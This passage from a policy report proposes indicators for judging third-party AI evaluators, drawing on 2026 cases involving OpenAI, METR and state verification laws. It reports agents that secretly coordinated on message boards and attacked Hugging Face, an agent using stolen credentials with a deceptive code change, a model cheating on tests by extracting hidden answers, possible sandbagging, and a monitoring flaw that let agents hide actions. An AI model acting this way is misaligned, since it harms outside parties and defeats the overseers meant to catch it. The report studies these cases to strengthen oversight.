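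*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published separately by one member, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose, the risks or opportunities it concerns, and the circumstances to which its results apply. An assessor can easily check whether a report includes this information, but deciding whether the test suits its stated purpose requires an expert.

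The Canadian institute favours openness but would keep some material secret, such as questions about weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the network's members had not settled how much evaluators should share or how flexible a report template should be. A strict template would make reports easier to score, but evaluations vary so much that some items would not apply to all of them.

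Governments have an interest in strict evaluation because they will face the consequences of a serious failure. They also want people to use AI, and the network lists "confident adoption" among its aims. Some of the network's members test models themselves, so they may prefer advice that fits their existing methods.

Developers have a more obvious interest in how outsiders judge them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the Forum's member companies, which develop frontier models. It gives three reasons to bring in a third party: to confirm the company's own results, to add independent methods, and to supply expertise the company lacks. Evaluations done for the last two reasons can be very different. For example, an outside biologist may greatly improve a company's test of biological risks and still depend entirely on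 the company for access and payment.

The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". This qualifier is sensible if an outsider has nothing to add, but a company could also use it to avoid an assessment that might find a problem. A useful indicator would be the share of major releases that had an outside assessment, with the company's reason for each exception.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on testing. OpenAI asks evaluators to say which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards resist attack. Each claim requires a different "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fair but may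 hide what a particular model can do with a better one.

OpenAI wants reports to include details of the tasks, the system, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the budget for each attempt. Some of these details let a reader test the evaluator's conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds in a cyberattack 2 per cent of the time, at a cost of $100 per attempt. An evaluator might call this a low success rate, but the average cost of a success is:

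$100 ÷ 0.02 = $5,000

OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success where they can repeat the attempt, because a criminal who expects to steal $1 million would not be deterred by 49 failures. It also advises them to say so if results were still improving at the largest budget they tried, since the model's real limit may be higher.

Reports should also explain how evaluators looked for misleading results. A model may have seen the answers before, exploited a fault in the scoring, refused to answer, or deliberately done badly because it recognised a test. The task may also be impossible. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples of the model's work for such problems in every assessment. An outsider could count the samples they reviewed.

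OpenAI has a commercial interest in some of the playbook's advice. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include a test with Codex, its coding agent, and suggests Codex's open-source version as a common harness for comparing companies' models. It makes sense to test a model in the product people will use. But a harness built by one competitor might favor that competitor's models, so evaluators who compare companies should try at least one other.

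OpenAI presents the playbook as a basis for wider standards in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already listed greater trust in OpenAI's own evaluations as one reason for inviting outsiders. I don't think this makes the technical advice wrong, since most of it would also help a hostile evaluator. The more important problem is that the playbook does not cover who pays the evaluator or who decides what to publish, so an evaluator could follow all its advice and still have a serious conflict of interest.

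### State laws and a voluntary accord

American lawmakers have mostly approached the subject through the "independent verification organisation" (IVO), a licensed private body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets criteria for safety and trustworthiness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the laws several states have enacted.

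| Law | Main requirement | What it asks of evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Organisations that want IVO status must obtain it from a state agency by 2028 | Expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Registration |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 | Qualified professionals must carry out the audit |
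| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | The state may choose up to five IVOs for a pilot programme | Expert leadership, and assessment against the state's risk standards |

None of the requirements in this summary measures the evaluators' finished work. Registration is the easiest to count, but it shows only that an auditor has registered. Documented methods are also easy to verify, and an agency can ask for CVs and accounts as evidence of expertise and independence. However, the auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though they had relevant degrees and certificates.

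Under SB 813, California will examine organisations that want to be IVOs, but developers do not have to hire one. Illinois requires large developers to commission an audit, so who counts as a "qualified" auditor will matter a great deal there. If the state accepts any experienced consultant, developers will have many auditors to choose from, including lenient ones.

Connecticut's pilot could produce better evidence than either. The state could give the same AI system to two of its five IVOs without telling them, and compare their findings. The state would learn little about the average IVO from so few organisations, but it might learn whether its risk standards are clear enough for two experts to apply them the same way.

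The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to get an assessment from a licensed IVO every six months. Frequent assessments suit systems that change quickly. But an AAL-2 audit takes months at least, so the schedule would leave little time between audits, and evaluators might settle for something closer to AAL-1.

The federal government has also relied on a voluntary accord, which the White House announced in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at the companies that signed. None of these commitments includes a measure of the auditor's quality, so a company could meet the second by hiring a weak auditor.

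The European Union was still working on the same question in June 2026, when the EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications the Office should expect of outside evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models.

Kalkar and colleagues think American lawmakers have concentrated too much on frontier companies and catastrophes. They argue that a model may need no outside evaluation when it drafts emails, but may need one when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. They want each finding to apply only to a particular version, setting and use. This would stop a company from advertising a narrow evaluation as approval of everything it sells. It would also create much more work for evaluators, and two of the four authors belong to an evaluator, Humane Intelligence. Their argument about job applicants still seems right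 to me, because a test of the model alone cannot show how an employer will use its scores.

### Will competition make evaluators better?

Supporters of licensed private verifiers want the government to set an acceptable level of risk, and hope that competing private organisations will find efficient ways to keep companies below it. Brundage and colleagues share some of this reasoning without committing to the plan. They doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move quickly enough, and they expect a large pool of auditors to encourage new methods. If there were only one official evaluator, a mistake in its method could affect every company.

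Critics such as Scholl expect evaluators to compete on speed and price instead. The evidence on emissions tests and credit ratings gives these critics good reason to worry that evaluators will be lenient.

Supporters can reply that a driver only wants the car to pass, whereas a hospital buying an AI system needs to know whether it works. An insurer that has to pay for failures also wants accurate evaluations. If such buyers prefer rigorously evaluated systems, developers have a reason to hire a rigorous evaluator.

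But the hospital doesn't choose the evaluator, and it may see only a summary with a passing result. If a lenient evaluator can issue the same summary at half the price, the developer will save money and the hospital won't know the evaluator was lenient. Competition can reward quality only if buyers can see it, and the difficulty of seeing it is the original problem with financial audits.

A licence is the supporters' main safeguard here, since an evaluator that approves dangerous systems could lose it. Whether this is enough depends on how often anyone checks. In an invented example, a lenient report keeps a client worth $500,000 in future profit, and losing the licence would cost the evaluator $5 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is at least:

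$500,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 0.10

If the regulator repeats one audit in 20 and always detects leniency, the chance of being caught is only 5 per cent, and a dishonest evaluator still profits from leniency. Repeating one audit in five would raise the chance to 20 per cent and deter the evaluator. But if the second team recognises only half of the lenient reports, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the evaluator breaks even. Regulators are also often reluctant to withdraw a licence, especially when there are only a few evaluators and the law requires companies to use one.

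The Gujarat experiment supports part of each side's case. Private audit firms became much more honest, but under a system where they no longer competed for clients. Brundage and colleagues want to move away from direct payment by audited companies and would require another source of payment at AAL-3. Kalkar and colleagues consider a common fund that would collect money from companies and pay qualified IVOs.

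Scholl's worry about innovation also applies to such a fund, and it matters in a field where the existing tests may be poor. But evaluators could still compete for the fund's work. The fund could give more assignments to those that find serious faults, including ones the usual tests miss, if a second team confirms them. The second team would need to judge the evidence for each fault directly instead of repeating the usual tests. The fund would also have to account for how many faults each system had to begin with, since an evaluator given a well-built system would otherwise seem to have done little work.

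## What AI evaluations show about candidate indicators

Seven indicators are a possible starting point for scoring AI evaluators: the access a developer granted, the time it allowed, the evaluator's financial independence, its freedom to publish, the detail in its report, its agreement with other evaluators, and the serious problems it missed. Evidence on all seven appeared in 2026, mostly from evaluations of OpenAI's models, so it may not apply to other developers.

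There are far fewer AI evaluations to judge than company audits. PCAOB inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits in one year, whereas OpenAI chose four organisations when it let outside evaluators work inside the company in November 2026. An evaluator that completed four large evaluations a year, with a one-in-four chance of missing a serious problem in each, would still have about a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴) of a year without a miss. AI systems also change faster than a company's accounts, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

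### Access granted

The simplest measure of access is the share of requested items that the developer provided. An evaluator might request ten items, including a version of the model without safety filters, training records and interviews with particular engineers. If it receives seven, it scores 70 per cent. But it could score 100 per cent by requesting only the seven it expected to get. A standard list of items would prevent this, though the measure would still count a minor document as much as a crucial interview.

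METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, has had very different access to OpenAI at different times. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it remote access to the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and described some internal incidents. METR could test what the model was able to do, but not whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, which it said would require deep access to internal systems.

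OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access after an incident in July, when about 1,200 of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test and about 700 of them attacked the software company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received over 70,000 messages and files and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

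They also received records of what individual agents had done and thought. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Both sets would have satisfied a checklist item that read "agents' records provided".

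Deep access can reveal problems that evaluators would probably miss if they could only send questions to the model. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

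Conversations may matter more than documents, though they are harder to count. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed said that contact with evaluators was part of the reason. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside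 safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. Jasmine Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once, including in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment. The public evidence does not establish which account is right. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak also feared OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship,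 since METR was one of the four organisations it chose in November. But the three also said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and a count of permitted interviews would not reveal that fear.

The November programme led to a dispute about what counts as access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on the evaluation.

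Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that their access fell short of Altman's pledge.

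A Redwood researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as Buck sees a drawback whether or not an evaluator gives a developer a worse safety rating for refusing access. If the evaluator makes its best guess about what it could not see, a developer with something to hide gains by hiding it. If the evaluator assumes the worst, insiders may know that the rating is wrong and stop taking it seriously, as happened when the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down for saying little about its security. Publishing the access score separately from the safety rating would avoid some of these problems, because readers could see how much of the rating was guesswork.

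### Time allowed

Person-days are a better measure of time than the length of a contract. METR's three investigators had at most 18 person-days at OpenAI. The original plan was a two-day visit, and without the two later visits they would not have seen most of the agents' records. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay for a narrower job, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

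The 18 person-days are a poor measure of METR's work because AI agents did most of the reading. Many records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The agents used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time.

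An evaluator that works this way should also report what share of the agents' findings its staff checked. If staff verify 60 of 400 findings against the records, the share is 15 per cent. Without that figure, an evaluator could claim to have examined everything when it had only run a program over it.

Developers can also game this indicator by delivering the final version late. Suppose two evaluators get four weeks, or 40 person-days, but the version that customers will use arrives three days before the end. They spend only 6 person-days on the product their report is supposed to describe. Counting person-days only from the arrival of the final version would remove the advantage of the delay. Slow connections and low usage limits can also waste days, so the report should state them.

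### Financial independence

The usual measure of an evaluator's financial independence is the share of its income that comes from the developer it evaluates. METR would get a nearly perfect score for the August investigation, because it took no payment and accepted only the computing credits, most of which were presumably used to read OpenAI's records.

Yet METR explained in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. Its staff knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which financial accounts would not have shown.

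Evaluators usually work under contracts with the companies they judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond issuers shopping for good credit ratings. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

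A pool would remove the threat of losing a fee, but the developer would still decide which evaluators get access. Some evaluators depend on that access more than others. Buck says Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers and would survive being shut out. A better indicator might be the share of an evaluator's planned work that would stop if one developer withdrew its cooperation. If three of its five planned projects need that developer's internal data, the figure is 60 per cent, even if the developer pays nothing.

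Either measure is fairly easy to get around. A developer's money can reach an evaluator through a foundation, and the evaluator's staff may own shares in the developer or hope to work there. OpenAI's rules for the November programme cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which should help with such cases. Friendship is harder to regulate. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks come to see the company's employees almost as friends.

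In a signed letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. This remedy is promising because a developer that excluded one group after a critical report would have to explain why the others could stay.

### Freedom to publish

METR did three pieces of work with OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and its freedom to publish was different each time.

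| Work | What OpenAI could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve the text, and legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | OpenAI's review had changed no conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation | Remove any non-public information, except the broad scope and terms of the work | The text marked every important redaction, and METR had edited the tone and emphasis after OpenAI's comments |
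| Review of the monitoring system | Remove sensitive information without METR being free to say so | The public version was a broad summary of a 61-page report |

A single independence score for METR would miss these differences. METR cautioned that the public should not treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval terms for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

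One possible measure is the share of completed evaluations that led to a public report. Outsiders rarely hear of unpublished evaluations, so they could easily overestimate this share. If an evaluator finishes ten evaluations and publishes six, the true figure is 60 per cent, but a reader who knows of only those six would calculate 100 per cent. For the measure to work, evaluators would have to register each evaluation before it began. They would also need a rule for how much a report must contain, since a one-page summary could otherwise count as publication.

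Counting redactions does not work well either, because a single deletion could do far more damage than many others if it removed the main finding. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty of them word for word in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. A simple count would suggest heavy censorship, but METR said the public version had lost nothing important beyond the gaps marked in the text.

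A more informative indicator is the share of a report's conclusions that it supports with stated facts, since readers have to take the rest on trust. Buck points to conclusions that rely on facts the report leaves out, such as "based on private facts, things look ok". A report that supports 9 of its 12 conclusions with stated facts scores 75 per cent. A low score is not always a fault, because publishing the details of a security hole might help an attacker. An evaluator could raise its score by dropping the conclusions it cannot support in public, and those may be the ones that matter most.

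Anthropic has promised evaluators not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

### Detail that lets others repeat the work

Re-performance, in which a second team tries to reproduce a report's published figures, tests the report's detail more strictly than a checklist does. It could be scored as the share of figures that the team reproduces within a margin set in advance, so reproducing 34 of 40 would score 85 per cent. Several cases from 2026 show how much the result can depend on details that a short report would leave out.

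METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some tests. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
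| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11 hours, although the model did the same things in both cases. METR considered none of the figures a robust measure. Two competent evaluators could publish these two results without an arithmetic error, so comparing their results means little until both state how they treated cheating. They would also need to use the same instructions, because METR believes a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

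On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which people can solve every environment. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of the task. If an evaluator reported a score without naming the harness, readers would not have enough information to repeat the result, and the evaluator could choose whichever score its client preferred.

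A repeatable result can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that check each solution. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A second team using the same tests would reproduce the error. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Because the audit concentrated on problems that models failed, it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. OpenAI also found faulty tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

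Checking a benchmark is not a complete solution, because the check can also go wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined a common method. The auditor rewords a question in a way that should not affect the answer, then changes its meaning in a way that should, and looks at how the model's scores move. They tried this on five safety benchmarks with two small models and found five ways in which the audit could produce its own conclusion:

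- The change never reaches the model. Their program was supposed to relabel the answer options, but on two benchmarks the scoring software still used the old labels. The results would have looked perfectly stable.
- The software misreads the answers. It understood only 44 per cent of one model's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong, so rewording a question changed how many answers it could read.
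- The scoring rule does not match the benchmark. A model scored 99 per cent on a test of bias, which looked like excellent fairness, but the program had treated the stereotyped sentences as correct.
- The margin of error ignores the link between a question and its reworded version. It can then be far too wide, which makes the results hard to interpret.
- The auditor expects the wrong response. One model's answers did not change when the question named a different social group. This could mean that the model was fair, but it was getting only 34 per cent right with three options to choose from, so it may just have been guessing.

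Li and colleagues introduced one fault while repairing another, and the resulting numbers looked plausible enough to publish. They therefore want auditors to publish a history of the errors they find and how each correction changes the results. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed their full six-point check, but none could have, because they had not finished implementing two of the points. Their case study shows that such faults happen, but a single case cannot show how often.

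Re-performance therefore requires more than running the original code again, which can catch a false figure but will repeat any fault in the code. A second team that writes its own software from the published description is more likely to notice that the result depends on an unstated choice. This requires a good description, which may be impossible to recover for older work. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a search for 15 kinds of failure in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers could not always measure a failure's effect, in some cases because nobody could reconstruct the original settings.

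The model may also no longer be available. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI later deactivated, and METR's investigators could not question it. A second team could still reanalyse the saved records. If developers had to keep such records for, say, a year, an oversight body could at least repeat the analysis at modest cost.

### Agreement between evaluators

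Suppose two teams each judge the same 50 safety claims by a developer.

| | Team B passes | Team B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A passes | 43 | 3 | 46 |
| Team A fails | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 5 | 50 |

They agree on 45 of the 50 claims, or 90 per cent, but chance alone would produce most of that:

chance agreement = (46/50 × 45/50) + (4/50 × 5/50) = 0.836

Cohen's kappa is then:

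(0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

The teams achieved only 39 per cent of the possible improvement over chance agreement. They agreed on just two of the seven claims that at least one team judged to have failed. A customer who wants to know which claims to distrust would learn more from that figure than from the 90 per cent agreement rate.

Kappa depends partly on how many of a developer's claims are bad. If both teams had passed 25 claims, both had failed 20 and they had again split on 5, raw agreement would still be 90 per cent but kappa would be about 0.80. Kappa tends to be low when few claims are bad, so comparing kappas between developers can be unfair to the evaluators. Fifty claims are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. The rough 95 per cent interval around 0.39 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

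The teams could have a high kappa and both be wrong. If both used SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests, they would reject the same correct programs. Shared AI tools can also lead teams to make the same mistakes. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a misleading description. METR's analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Two evaluation firms that relied on the same model could easily agree on a similarly lenient account.

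Agreement is most informative when the teams work separately and use different methods. Evaluators who know they will be scored on agreement have a reason to compare notes or to give the answer they expect from everyone else. Disagreements should therefore go to a third team that examines the evidence, rather than automatically counting against the minority.

### Serious problems found later

The most direct indicator of poor work is a serious problem that the evaluator should have found but did not:

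share found = serious problems reported ÷ (problems reported + problems found later)

If an evaluator reports six serious problems and two more come to light within a year, it found 75 per cent of the serious problems known by then. The true share may be lower, because other problems may still be hidden. Like restatements in auditing, the figure is also available too late to help anyone who has already relied on the report.

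The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to decide what an evaluator should have found. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but saw OpenAI's detection of this as a good sign that the company would also detect worse tendencies. The attack began fifteen days later. OpenAI researchers told METR in August that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

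This was probably not a miss by METR, because its evaluation concentrated on what the model could do and only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair rule would count a problem as a miss only if it existed at the time, fell within the evaluation's stated scope and was visible with the access the evaluator had. But this rule would also reward evaluators for agreeing to a narrow scope. Publishing a separate list of serious problems outside the scope would let readers judge whether the scope was well chosen.

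Changes to a system make it hard to tell whether a flaw found later was there when evaluators reviewed it. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches. If someone finds a vulnerability next year, it may be one the evaluators missed, one OpenAI failed to fix or one OpenAI introduced later.

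Evaluators can raise this score by calling minor faults serious. If the evaluator above had added twelve such faults, it would have found 18 of 20 problems, or 90 per cent. Evaluators can also avoid difficult systems and hope that nobody rechecks their work. The developer usually controls the evidence of later failures and may also prefer that nobody checks. A low number of later discoveries is good evidence only if someone has searched for them, for example by having a second team recheck a random sample of completed evaluations, like the back-checks of Gujarat's auditors.

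### The seven indicators in one table

The seven indicators were put together for this report as an illustration. No regulator or standards body has adopted them as a set, and nobody has validated them against a separate measure of the quality of AI evaluations.

| Indicator | Possible calculation | Main lesson from the 2026 cases | Likely gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Share of a standard list provided, with interviews counted separately | Who selects the data and approves the interviews matters as much as the amount | Unhelpful documents in bulk; requests only for what is on offer |
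| Time allowed | Person-days with the final version, plus the share of AI-produced findings that people checked | Days say little about effort when AI agents do the reading | Late delivery; low usage limits |
| Financial independence | Share of income from the developer, and share of planned work that needs its cooperation | An unpaid evaluator can still depend on access | Payment through third parties; hopes of a job |
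| Freedom to publish | Share of registered evaluations published, and share of conclusions with stated support | Terms differ between evaluations by the same organisation | Thin summaries; omission of awkward conclusions |
| Reproducible detail | Share of results that a second team reproduces | Scoring rules and harnesses can change a result enormously | Long reports that leave out the decisive setting |
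| Agreement between evaluators | Cohen's kappa, and agreement on failed claims | Evaluators with a shared method or AI tool can make the same mistake | Comparing notes; passing everything |
| Serious problems found later | Problems reported as a share of all those known after a year | Scope, access and later changes make a miss hard to define | Narrow scope; minor faults labelled serious |
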